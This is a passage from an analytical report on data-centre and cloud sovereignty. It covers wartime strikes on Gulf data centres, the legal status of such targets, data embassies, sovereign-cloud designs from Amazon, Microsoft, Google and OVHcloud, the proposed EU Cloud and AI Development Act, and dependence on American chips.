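*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. It notes that hitting any foreign-run data centre, including one of Alibaba's, would have damaged the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest. An American one was more attractive still because technology companies drive the American stock market. This is an inference about motives, but it fits what the Guards announced. The sites were within Iran's range, and the provider's nationality made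 them more attractive targets.

The attacks also weaken the case for keeping all of a country's data within its borders. A bank that had kept every copy of its records in Bahrain would have lost them, even if this satisfied the strictest localisation law.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, the owner's nationality doesn't make a building a target. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States haven't joined the treaty that contains this definition, but the definition binds them as customary law.

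A data centre is therefore a lawful target only if that particular building serves the armed forces or is about to; the company's contract with an army is not enough. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer in The Hague, told The Intercept (2026) that legality depends on "the specific facility, at the specific moment". An attacker in doubt must treat the site as civilian, so a strike to find out what a data centre does would be unlawful.

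It is not publicly known whether any army was using the three Amazon sites. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, but its rules normally require it to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware thought some contractor and non-operational data might have been affected.

Lawyers disagree more about a building that serves both soldiers and civilians. If 20 of a data centre's 1,000 servers analyse drone footage for an army, the United States and Israel hold that the whole building is a military objective and that the attacker doesn't have to count the other 980 servers as civilian damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count them. The attacker would then have to weigh their loss against the military gain, which could be small if the army had copies elsewhere, and consider a narrower method, such as a cyberattack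 on the 20 servers.

On both views the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries, such as those caused when a hospital loses a critical system. Inconvenience doesn't count, so a day without banking apps would not matter legally unless it led to physical harm. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) argues that strikes like Iran's risk being indiscriminate and unlawful. Just Security's article finds the public evidence too thin for a final judgement. That seems right, although Iran's stated reason for the strikes counts against it.

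Armies also have a duty to take practicable steps to keep military work away from civilian systems. South Korea, for instance, has a separate defence data centre. Cloud providers often put customers on shared machines and separate them only by software, which does not protect civilian systems from a bomb. Hickey and colleagues mention reports that American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

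### Data embassies

A host can agree to give up some of its powers over a site. In a data embassy, one state keeps data in another under a treaty that protects the data from the host's officials. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg, under an agreement signed in 2017. The embassy holds copies of ten essential databases, including the population, land and business registers, so that Estonia could keep governing if an attack or invasion destroyed its systems at home.

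Estonia's servers are in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg government, which also provides electricity and guards. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part without permission, and the agreement protects the equipment and data from search and seizure. Ordinary diplomatic law protects embassies and their archives but wasn't written for server rooms, so the two countries spelled out the immunities themselves. Estonia runs the systems, so no company from a third country controls the Estonian government's access to its data.

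Gulf states want to offer something similar commercially, and for AI. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 under which foreign customers' data in its data centres is subject to the law of their own country. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 with three versions of the idea:

| Type of hub | Who uses it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its exclusive use | That government's, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia |
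| Extended | An operator and its customers | The law of a foreign country that has made an agreement with Saudi Arabia |
| Virtual | Foreign customers of a provider in Saudi Arabia | The law of a designated foreign country, for the customers' data |

France and the UAE also agreed in February 2025 to explore "virtual data embassies" as part of an AI partnership.

These arrangements could reassure a European ministry that wants cheap Gulf electricity but doesn't want Saudi police reading its files. They remove only the host's legal claim, however. If an American company runs the hub, American authorities can still use a warrant to get the data, because Saudi Arabia can't waive another government's authority. The host could also break its promise, though it would lose other customers. A treaty with Bahrain wouldn't have protected a foreign customer's files from Iranian drones either.

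### Location and nationality together

The machines can be inside or outside the customer's country, and the provider can be domestic or foreign, which gives four combinations. The table shows which governments have a practical way to take each action. "Own" is the customer's government, "home" is a foreign provider's home state, "host" is a foreign country where the machines stand, and "supplier" is the country that controls sales of the chips.

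| Provider and site | Read data | Stop the service | Seize the hardware | Block new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic provider, at home | Own | Own | Own | Supplier, own |
| Foreign provider, at home | Own, home | Own, home | Own | Supplier, home, own |
| Domestic provider, abroad | Own, host | Own, host | Host | Supplier, host, own |
| Foreign provider, abroad | Home, host | Home, host | Host | Supplier, home, host |

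The table leaves out a government's ordinary power to demand files from a customer on its own territory, wherever the customer stores them. It also covers only cases in which the provider holds the encryption keys. Estonia's data embassy fits the third row, except that its treaty with Luxembourg removes most of the powers Luxembourg would otherwise have. In the fourth row, the provider's home country and the host country may be the same, as when a Kenyan start-up rents Amazon's machines in Virginia.

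When governments disagree over the same site, who prevails depends on what each wants. A running service needs the provider's software and the host country's electricity, so either government can stop it and neither can easily keep it running alone. The government that wants a service stopped therefore usually prevails over one that wants it to continue. A government that wants to read data has a similar advantage over one that wants it kept secret, because it needs only one copy, while the other has to stop everyone who can reach the data.

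### An American region in Frankfurt

Suppose the United States puts a German company on its sanctions list, and a Frankfurt court orders the company's American cloud provider to keep serving it. The American parent risks prosecution at home, so its engineers remove the customer's access. The German court can then fine the provider's German subsidiary, freeze its bank accounts and award damages, and police can guard the provider's building. These measures can restore access only if people in Germany can run the service without the parent.

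Germany would prevail if it wanted the region closed and the United States wanted it open. German officials could cut off the electricity, and the American government could do little except threaten tariffs.

When an American provider runs a data centre in Germany, both governments can obtain the data stored there. A German prosecutor can serve an order on the local company, and an American prosecutor can serve a warrant on the parent. The provider may face a fine under European privacy law for obeying the American warrant, which gives it a reason to object in court, but a fine after the handover doesn't reverse the disclosure. Germany can also limit the installation of new chips through building permits and grid connections, and the United States can limit it by requiring export licences for the chips.

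Germany's best protection is probably the size of the EU market, although that deters a general cut-off more than it protects a single customer.

### A Chinese region in Malaysia

Alibaba Cloud's data centres in Malaysia depend on three governments. China can instruct the company's headquarters to copy data or close accounts. Malaysia can search the sites, question local staff, withdraw permits and cut the power. The United States lacks the authority over Alibaba that it has over Amazon, but its headquarters test bars anyone from selling Alibaba advanced chips for a Malaysian site without a licence.

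If Beijing wanted a Malaysian customer cut off, Alibaba would almost certainly comply, and Malaysia could punish the company only afterwards. Chinese law gives Alibaba little excuse to refuse a Malaysian demand for data, because the files aren't stored in China. In practice, though, its local staff might lack access to the files the Malaysian police wanted.

Malaysia can also restrict the movement of American AI chips out of the country. In July 2025, under American pressure to stop smuggling, it began requiring a permit to export or transship them. A Chinese company would therefore need a permit to move its Nvidia servers from Johor to Shenzhen if relations deteriorated. The rule serves the US government's interests, and Malaysia imposed it partly to keep receiving chips itself.

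A Malaysian bank has different worries from a German one. Alibaba has a smaller share of the Malaysian market than American providers have of Europe's, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are building there, so a bank has alternatives within the country. But Malaysia trades heavily with China, so its government may be reluctant to confront Beijing over one customer's data.

### Whether the chip supplier matters more

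Some would say that the source of the chips matters more than either location or operator. Nearly all accelerators are American designs, so American export rules apply to them. A government with its own data centres, its own cloud company and loyal engineers would still depend on Washington for hardware. The supplier appears in the last column of every row in the table above.

The objection is strong over several years. If the world's computing power grows as fast as Epoch AI estimates that chip sales do, a country that receives no new chips keeps its existing computing power, but its share of the world total halves every nine months. It could still run its tax office, but it would have no chance of training a leading model.

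Washington's leverage through Nvidia is weak over hours or days. An installed chip can start without its maker's permission, and making the processor doesn't give Nvidia access to a ministry's files. Washington could forbid Nvidia to send repairs and software updates, but the harm would be gradual, whereas the operator's home state can stop a service the same day.

The supply chain also spans several countries. Heyes notes that Taiwan's TSMC has about two-thirds or more of the market for making other companies' chips, that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and that China does nearly 90% of the world's rare-earth processing. She suggests that fear of Chinese retaliation was one reason President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The United States has the strongest position in this chain, but other countries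 can retaliate if it uses that position against them.

The objection would be much stronger if chips had a remote off switch, because the supplier's government could then stop a data centre as quickly as the operator's government could. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches and argued against adding them. By then, some members of Congress had proposed that advanced chips should at least report their location.

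## Sovereign clouds and ownership rules: what they remove and what they leave

A government that wants a cloud service to survive a dispute with the provider's home state needs staff who will keep running it and software they can repair. Many companies' products promise some of this as "sovereign clouds", which are cloud services designed or sold to limit foreign control. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a market survey for Stanford University, sorts the American hyperscalers' products into clouds that the companies run themselves with extra controls, clouds that a local partner runs on their technology, and clouds disconnected from their networks. European-owned providers are another option.

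A buyer can compare these designs by how far each one stops a foreign government from reading data, cutting off the service, or withholding updates and new chips.

### Local storage and local keys

The weakest design keeps data in a chosen territory and changes little else. In February 2025, for example, Microsoft completed its EU Data Boundary, which keeps European customers' data in its main cloud services within the EU and a few neighbouring countries. This helps customers comply with localisation laws. But Microsoft still owns and runs the machines, so an American warrant or sanctions order works much as before.

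Encryption keys held locally protect stored files better, and Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep their keys outside its cloud and withdraw them at any time. The keys don't help against a cut-off, because a ministry that loses its account can't reach its files. Microsoft and Amazon promise to fight suspension orders in court and to compensate customers for disclosures that violate European privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues reasonably treat these promises as an admission that the companies remain exposed to American law.

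### Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud opened in Brandenburg in January 2026, and the company plans to invest €7.8 billion in it by 2040. It is much more separate from the rest of Amazon's cloud than an ordinary region is. According to InfoQ's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), it has its own permissions service, billing system and name servers, all within the EU. A change to the master record of permissions in Virginia therefore doesn't spread to Brandenburg, as it would to Frankfurt or Milan. Customers of Amazon's ordinary cloud need a new account to use the sovereign one.

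AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists four German companies behind the service. One employs the operating staff, one owns the infrastructure, one holds the security certificates, and the fourth is their parent. Only EU residents working in the EU control daily operations, and Amazon is gradually moving to a staff of EU citizens only. According to Amazon's *Built, operated, controlled, and secured in Europe*, authorised staff also have independent access to a copy of the source code needed to maintain the services. In a long dispute, they could repair faults without help from Amazon in Seattle, but would struggle to replace the much larger workforce that develops the software.

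Amazon's remaining control comes from ownership. The German parent company keeps its own accounts, but Techzine's *Is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud sovereign enough?* notes that Amazon is still its ultimate owner. AWS stresses that the managing directors must act in the German company's interests. But the company is a GmbH, a German private limited company, whose shareholders can normally give the managing directors binding instructions and dismiss them at any time. The directors of a German public company have more independence.

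The directors must refuse an instruction that would break the law. European privacy law therefore gives them a good reason not to hand over a customer's emails, but they may have a weaker legal reason to keep serving a customer whose contract Amazon has ended. That contract is with Amazon's Luxembourg company, not with any of the four German ones. The service has an advisory board of three Amazon employees and two independent members, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*. The board's job is to provide expertise and accountability, not to run the company.

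Amazon staff in the United States shouldn't be able to retrieve data stored in Brandenburg, so an American prosecutor would have to rely on the untested argument that ownership alone gives Amazon legal control of the data.

### French operators with American software

Bleu and S3NS are French companies that run American software. The telecoms company Orange and the IT services company Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's Azure cloud and office programs. The defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software. French companies employ the administrators and control their log-ins.

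An American court can order Microsoft to hand over data it controls, but Microsoft doesn't own Bleu and shouldn't have access to Bleu's customers' files. Meinhardt and colleagues call this arrangement a jurisdictional "shield" and consider Amazon's shield narrower, because Amazon owns its European service.

The American company still writes the software. In theory, an update could contain code that copies data or disables the service. The operator can test each update before installing it, but no operator can check every line of a system that large. A more likely problem is that the United States forbids Microsoft or Google to send updates. Bleu and S3NS could keep running the versions they had installed, but the security risks would grow. Vincent Strubel, the head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, argued in January 2026, a month after his agency certified S3NS, that no cloud provider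 controls all the technology it uses.

### Disconnected clouds

A disconnected cloud runs on the customer's premises or at another secure site and doesn't need to contact the company that made it. The strictest kind, called "air-gapped", has no link to the internet, so staff must bring in updates by hand or through a tightly controlled transfer. BWI, the German armed forces' IT company, chose a Google system of this kind in May 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues mention that the company DNeX operates similar systems in Malaysia and that Amazon supplies them to British intelligence agencies. Microsoft, which expanded its sovereign range in October 2026, offers a disconnected version alongside its public cloud and its partnerships with companies such as Bleu.

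No provider appears to have published a test of a large disconnected system running for months without updates, so nobody outside the companies can say how long one would last. The first limit may come from the software. Standard Azure Local installations have a 30-day limit on going without a connection to Azure, so customers who expect to be cut off need the disconnected edition. The operator must also be able to renew the system's internal security certificates without the maker's help.

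Security flaws accumulate more slowly. Microsoft fixes more than 1,000 flaws a year across its products, so a customer that went six months without updates would miss about 500 fixes, though many would be for products it doesn't use. An air gap keeps out most attackers who might use those flaws, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee or an infected memory stick.

Hardware would probably last longest. If accelerators failed at the rate Meta reported for its own, at most 9.1% a year, about three-quarters would still work after three years without replacements (0.909³ = 0.75). A well-designed disconnected system could therefore run for years, probably, but security officials might stop trusting it with sensitive work after a few months.

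This design also limits what a government can do about an AI model. Google has offered its Gemini models on its disconnected cloud since 2025. An order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026 could block new versions, but it would be hard to enforce against a copy already running on a disconnected system in Germany. However, the customer can use only the machines on site and cannot draw on rented chips when demand rises. Meinhardt and colleagues also report doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are, given how closely European defence agencies work with American providers.

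### A European owner

OVHcloud is a French provider whose founding family holds most of its shares, so no American parent company can give it instructions. Its public cloud runs on OpenStack, open-source software that it can keep using and modify without anyone's permission. The European Central Bank has selected OVHcloud for the digital euro, a planned electronic form of cash.

OVHcloud is still exposed to foreign courts and suppliers. It owns a subsidiary with data centres in the United States, which might give an American court grounds to claim authority over it, and a Canadian judge has already ordered it to produce data from Europe. It also depends on other companies' products. When ANSSI first certified an OVHcloud service in 2021, that service ran on software from VMware, an American company that Broadcom later bought. Broadcom then changed the licences for commercial reasons, with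 no government involved, and European cloud companies complained of steep price rises.

The table compares the designs, assuming that the customer and the data centre are in the EU and that the United States is the foreign government.

| Design | Example | Disclosure | Cut-off | No new updates or chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local storage | Microsoft's EU Data Boundary | Exposed, unless the customer holds the keys | Microsoft can do it remotely | Service ages and stops growing |
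| Local staff under an American parent | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Harder, but the parent may have legal control | Local staff would have to act, on the owner's instructions | Staff can repair the software from their copy of the code; no new chips |
| American software, French operator | Bleu, S3NS | Difficult without the operator's help | No ordinary remote switch | Security declines over months; no new chips |
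| Disconnected installation | Google Distributed Cloud | Very difficult | No remote connection to use | Runs on, with growing risk; no new chips |
| European owner | OVHcloud | Possible through American operations | Only through suppliers | Open-source parts can continue; no new chips |

A European owner isn't always the safest choice. For a single military system, an air-gapped American product may be harder for the US government to switch off than an internet-connected European cloud that uses licensed American software. A European provider has the advantage when the customer needs a large service that many people can reach and engineers can keep improving.

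### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order against Anthropic, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort sovereign clouds into official levels (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The proposal responds to the EU's dependence on foreign providers. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while three foreign hyperscalers hold over 70%. The Commission considers the special versions that providers have launched for Europe inadequate, because they remain exposed to foreign laws and possible disruption.

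It would create four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the criteria, which are cumulative:

| Level | Foreign-controlled provider | Staff | Foreign software | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, with one condition about its home country's laws | Some support may come from outside the EU | Allowed | The provider, then a national authority |
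| 2 | Allowed if its owner can't obtain data, disrupt the service or impose foreign sanctions | In the EU | Allowed, with source-code audits of security-relevant parts and an exit plan | Independent auditor, then a national authority |
| 3 | Excluded, unless the Commission has recognised its home country | EU citizens in the EU | As for level 2 | As for level 2 |
| 4 | Excluded | EU citizens in the EU | No foreign control over its development and maintenance | As for level 2, with a stricter security certificate |

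All four levels require the provider to be established in the EU and to keep its infrastructure there. Customer data must generally stay there too. A public body can make exceptions at the first three levels, and level 4 applies the rule only to sensitive data.

The condition at level 1 seems aimed at China, though the bill doesn't name it. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country has no law requiring it to report software flaws to the authorities before the flaws are known to have been exploited. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Alibaba or Huawei would probably fail this test no matter how many European staff they hired.

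### How the bill would measure control

The bill defines control as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. Auditors would trace the ownership chain to its end and identify everyone with at least 5% of the capital or votes, which is a threshold for disclosure, not a limit on foreign shares. They would also examine where the headquarters is, who appoints the directors, who can veto decisions, and whether the company depends on a lender or supplier.

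This last question could cause trouble for Bleu and S3NS. Under a note in the annexes, joint ventures between European and foreign companies can qualify, apparently for level 3. But under the same annexes, a very long supply agreement may count as evidence of control if it gives the supplier as much influence as owning shares would. Bleu relies on Microsoft and S3NS on Google, and neither can easily replace its supplier. Both seem likely to reach level 3 if auditors focus on who runs the service, but they would almost certainly fail level 4 because American companies control the development of their software.

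Level 4 may be hard to reach even for a provider that uses open-source software. An American foundation oversees OpenStack, for instance, and auditors would have to decide whether that amounts to effective control. There is a good case that it doesn't, because a European company can copy the code and develop it independently.

### Whether an American-owned provider could qualify

An American-owned provider could fairly easily reach level 1, and many observers expect it to reach level 2 as well. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* describes both levels as open to the large American hyperscalers. Irion and Warso (2026) agree in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that level 2 leaves room for the hyperscalers' sovereign clouds.

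The wording of level 2 is stricter than this consensus suggests. A foreign-controlled provider must show that it has prevented access by its home state and that its owner can't make it apply foreign sanctions. The suggested evidence includes proof that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for data. Amazon's European staff could offer good evidence of technical inability. Legal inability is harder to prove, because a GmbH's owner can normally give it instructions. But the list of evidence is only indicative, so the outcome would depend heavily on how auditors and national authorities applied it.

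At level 3, an American-owned provider would need the Commission to recognise the United States as an "associated third country". To be recognised, a country must have an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately and must give European providers open access to its market and public contracts. It must also have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service or to apply sanctions that European law doesn't accept, and no measures that hold back advanced technology.

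Read literally, these conditions exclude the United States, which has broad sanctions powers and controls chip exports. But Irion worries that the Commission could recognise a country after the act has passed, when American pressure might affect the decision. She and Warso want a public consultation and a published assessment against each condition. While preparing the bill, the Commission discussed its options with Japan, Switzerland and Britain, which look like more plausible candidates.

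### Which purchases the bill would bind

The bill would bind public bodies, not companies in general. Governments would have a year after the law took effect to identify public activities that help preserve "public order" in critical sectors such as health and energy, or in areas such as defence, policing and justice. They would assign each activity to level 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies would need at least level 1.

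A town could therefore put its swimming-pool bookings on a level 1 service, while the border police might need level 3 or 4. A public hospital in Milan would need level 2 or higher if Italy judged that its work preserved public order, but a private bank in the same city could use any cloud. Private companies in critical sectors may assess their own risks, and the Commission could later make these assessments compulsory.

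If a risk assessment requires a move to another cloud, the body would have at most 12 months to do so. But public buyers could set aside the rules in exceptional cases: if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender within the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. When buying innovative cloud or AI services, they would also have to give credit for a bidder's contribution to European technology. Mondaq reports that this credit would be capped at 15 points out of 120, so it would affect the result only in a close contest.

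Irion estimates that about 70% of public-sector activities would fall under level 1. She argues that the bill would therefore mostly preserve the present market, and that its levels could become a ceiling on what authorities may demand. The Commission responds that this is proportionate, since most public services don't need the strongest protection. That seems right for swimming-pool bookings, but "public order" is a vague test for deciding which services need it. Irion also finds a gap in the rules on AI. From level 2 upwards, foreign-run AI systems may not train on data generated by using the service, but the ban doesn't explicitly cover everything a customer uploads, or the provider's own training within the EU.

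American companies, by contrast, object that the bill discriminates against them. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, gives the view of CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. The bill does treat providers differently according to who controls them, which is its purpose at the upper levels. The charge of discrimination is less convincing at level 1, where most purchases would fall and American companies could still compete.

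The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the bill as legislation in progress on 18 November, and the European Parliament and the member states both have to approve the final text before it becomes law. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that some members of the Parliament wanted to reduce dependence on foreign providers. If the bill took effect in January 2028, governments would finish their first risk assessments by January 2029, and some migrations could last until January 2030.

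### French percentages and Chinese licences

France has an ownership rule. ANSSI's SecNumCloud certificate, in the version used since 2022, requires a provider to have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. A shareholder from outside the EU may hold at most 24% of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together at most 39%. For example, an American company could hold 20% and a Canadian fund 15%, but a further 5% for a Japanese investor would bring the total to 40% and break the rule.

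Fixed percentages are easy to check, but they can exclude a harmless company. A provider with 45% of its shares spread among hundreds of foreign pension funds would fail the French test, though it might well pass the Commission's because none of the funds controls it. The Commission's test is better at catching influence through loans and contracts, but it leaves more to the judgement of auditors, whom the providers choose and pay.

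China acted earlier and went further. Only Chinese companies can hold the main licences for running public clouds there, so American providers have had to work through local operators. The Chinese company 21Vianet has run Microsoft's Azure in China since 2014. In 2017 Amazon agreed to sell the physical equipment of its Beijing region to its local operator, Sinnet, for up to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million).

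China has used an older version of the Bleu and S3NS design for more than a decade. It gives Chinese officials an operator they can command, which protects the state more than customers. It did not shield Chinese operators from the American chip controls of 2022, because they need a licence for Nvidia's best chips whichever company wrote their software.

### What sovereignty costs

Meinhardt and colleagues find that sovereign versions of American clouds are more expensive and complicated to run than ordinary ones. A separate cloud needs its own staff, control systems and spare machines, and has fewer customers to pay for them. It may also offer fewer services. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud opened with about 90, compared with more than 200 in the ordinary cloud.

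An estimate commissioned by a trade group with American backing puts the cost of cloud sovereignty at €115 billion over ten years, or €11.5 billion a year. That is about €26 a year for each of the EU's 450 million residents. The group has an interest in a high figure, though that doesn't by itself make the estimate wrong. Any such total depends heavily on how much work has to move and how much more the new services cost.

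The next table illustrates this with invented figures. It assumes that European public bodies spend €20 billion a year on foreign clouds and that moving a workload costs half of what they spend on it in a year.

| Share of spending that moves | Ten-year cost if new services cost 20% more | Ten-year cost if they cost 50% more |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | €50 billion | €110 billion |
| 30% | €15 billion | €33 billion |

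The highest total is more than seven times the lowest. The Commission's bill is closer to the second row, because many public bodies could stay with American providers at level 1.

Supporters of sovereignty rules can also argue that the spending would protect Europe against the losses from a cut-off. If a general cut-off would cost Europe €200 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is €2 billion a year, or about €20 billion over ten years. On these figures, it would be worth spending €15 billion, but not €33 billion, on a move that prevented the whole loss. This favours moving the most critical services first. Some of the extra spending would also pay European engineers and return to governments as tax.

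Moving can also save money, at least for simpler software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 by replacing Microsoft's office programs, with one-off costs of about €9 million. Replacing a hyperscaler's databases and AI services would be much harder.

Capacity may be a bigger obstacle than price. Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026) describes European providers as growing but still a fraction of the size of the three American ones. OVHcloud's revenue was about €1.1 billion in its 2025 financial year. Amazon's cloud takes in that much in about three days, based on Synergy Research Group's figures for the third quarter of 2026. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and would limit permit procedures in special zones to 12 months.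 Those zones would also be open to foreign companies, so not all of the extra capacity would be European-run.

### Sovereignty washing

Critics accuse providers of "sovereignty washing", or selling a service as sovereign while a foreign company or government keeps much of the control over it. The charge is fair when the product offers little more than local storage. It is less fair to Bleu and S3NS, whose customers have gained real protection against remote access and sudden cut-offs. Amazon's European service falls between these cases, because its technical separation is much stronger than its separation of ownership.

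Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the American companies' sovereignty products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". A country that buys a complete package of chips, software and models from one company may gain control over daily operations but find it harder to leave that company. Smaller firms around the world also build most of their sovereign products on foreign technology. The Stanford survey covers only a selection of products and relies mostly on public information, so it is better evidence of what companies offer than of how well the protections work. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend treating sovereignty as a choice among dependencies and preferring open-source AI where possible, which would at least give a customer software that no supplier can withdraw.

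None of the designs removes the dependence on American chips. Sovereign AI projects reportedly bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, which means that much of what governments spend on independence goes to an American chipmaker. Deutsche Telekom, for example, runs its industrial AI cloud in Germany on Nvidia's hardware. American export controls on Nvidia's chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

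The Commission's bill leaves hardware out of all four levels, which Irion criticises because software and hardware depend on each other. The omission is understandable, since a provider of AI computing could hardly qualify for level 4 if its chips had to be free of foreign control. But it means a cloud could earn the highest European rating and still need the US government's permission to expand. European alternatives to foreign AI chips are a long way off. The French company SiPearl designs processors for European supercomputers, but they are general-purpose chips rather than AI accelerators, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan.
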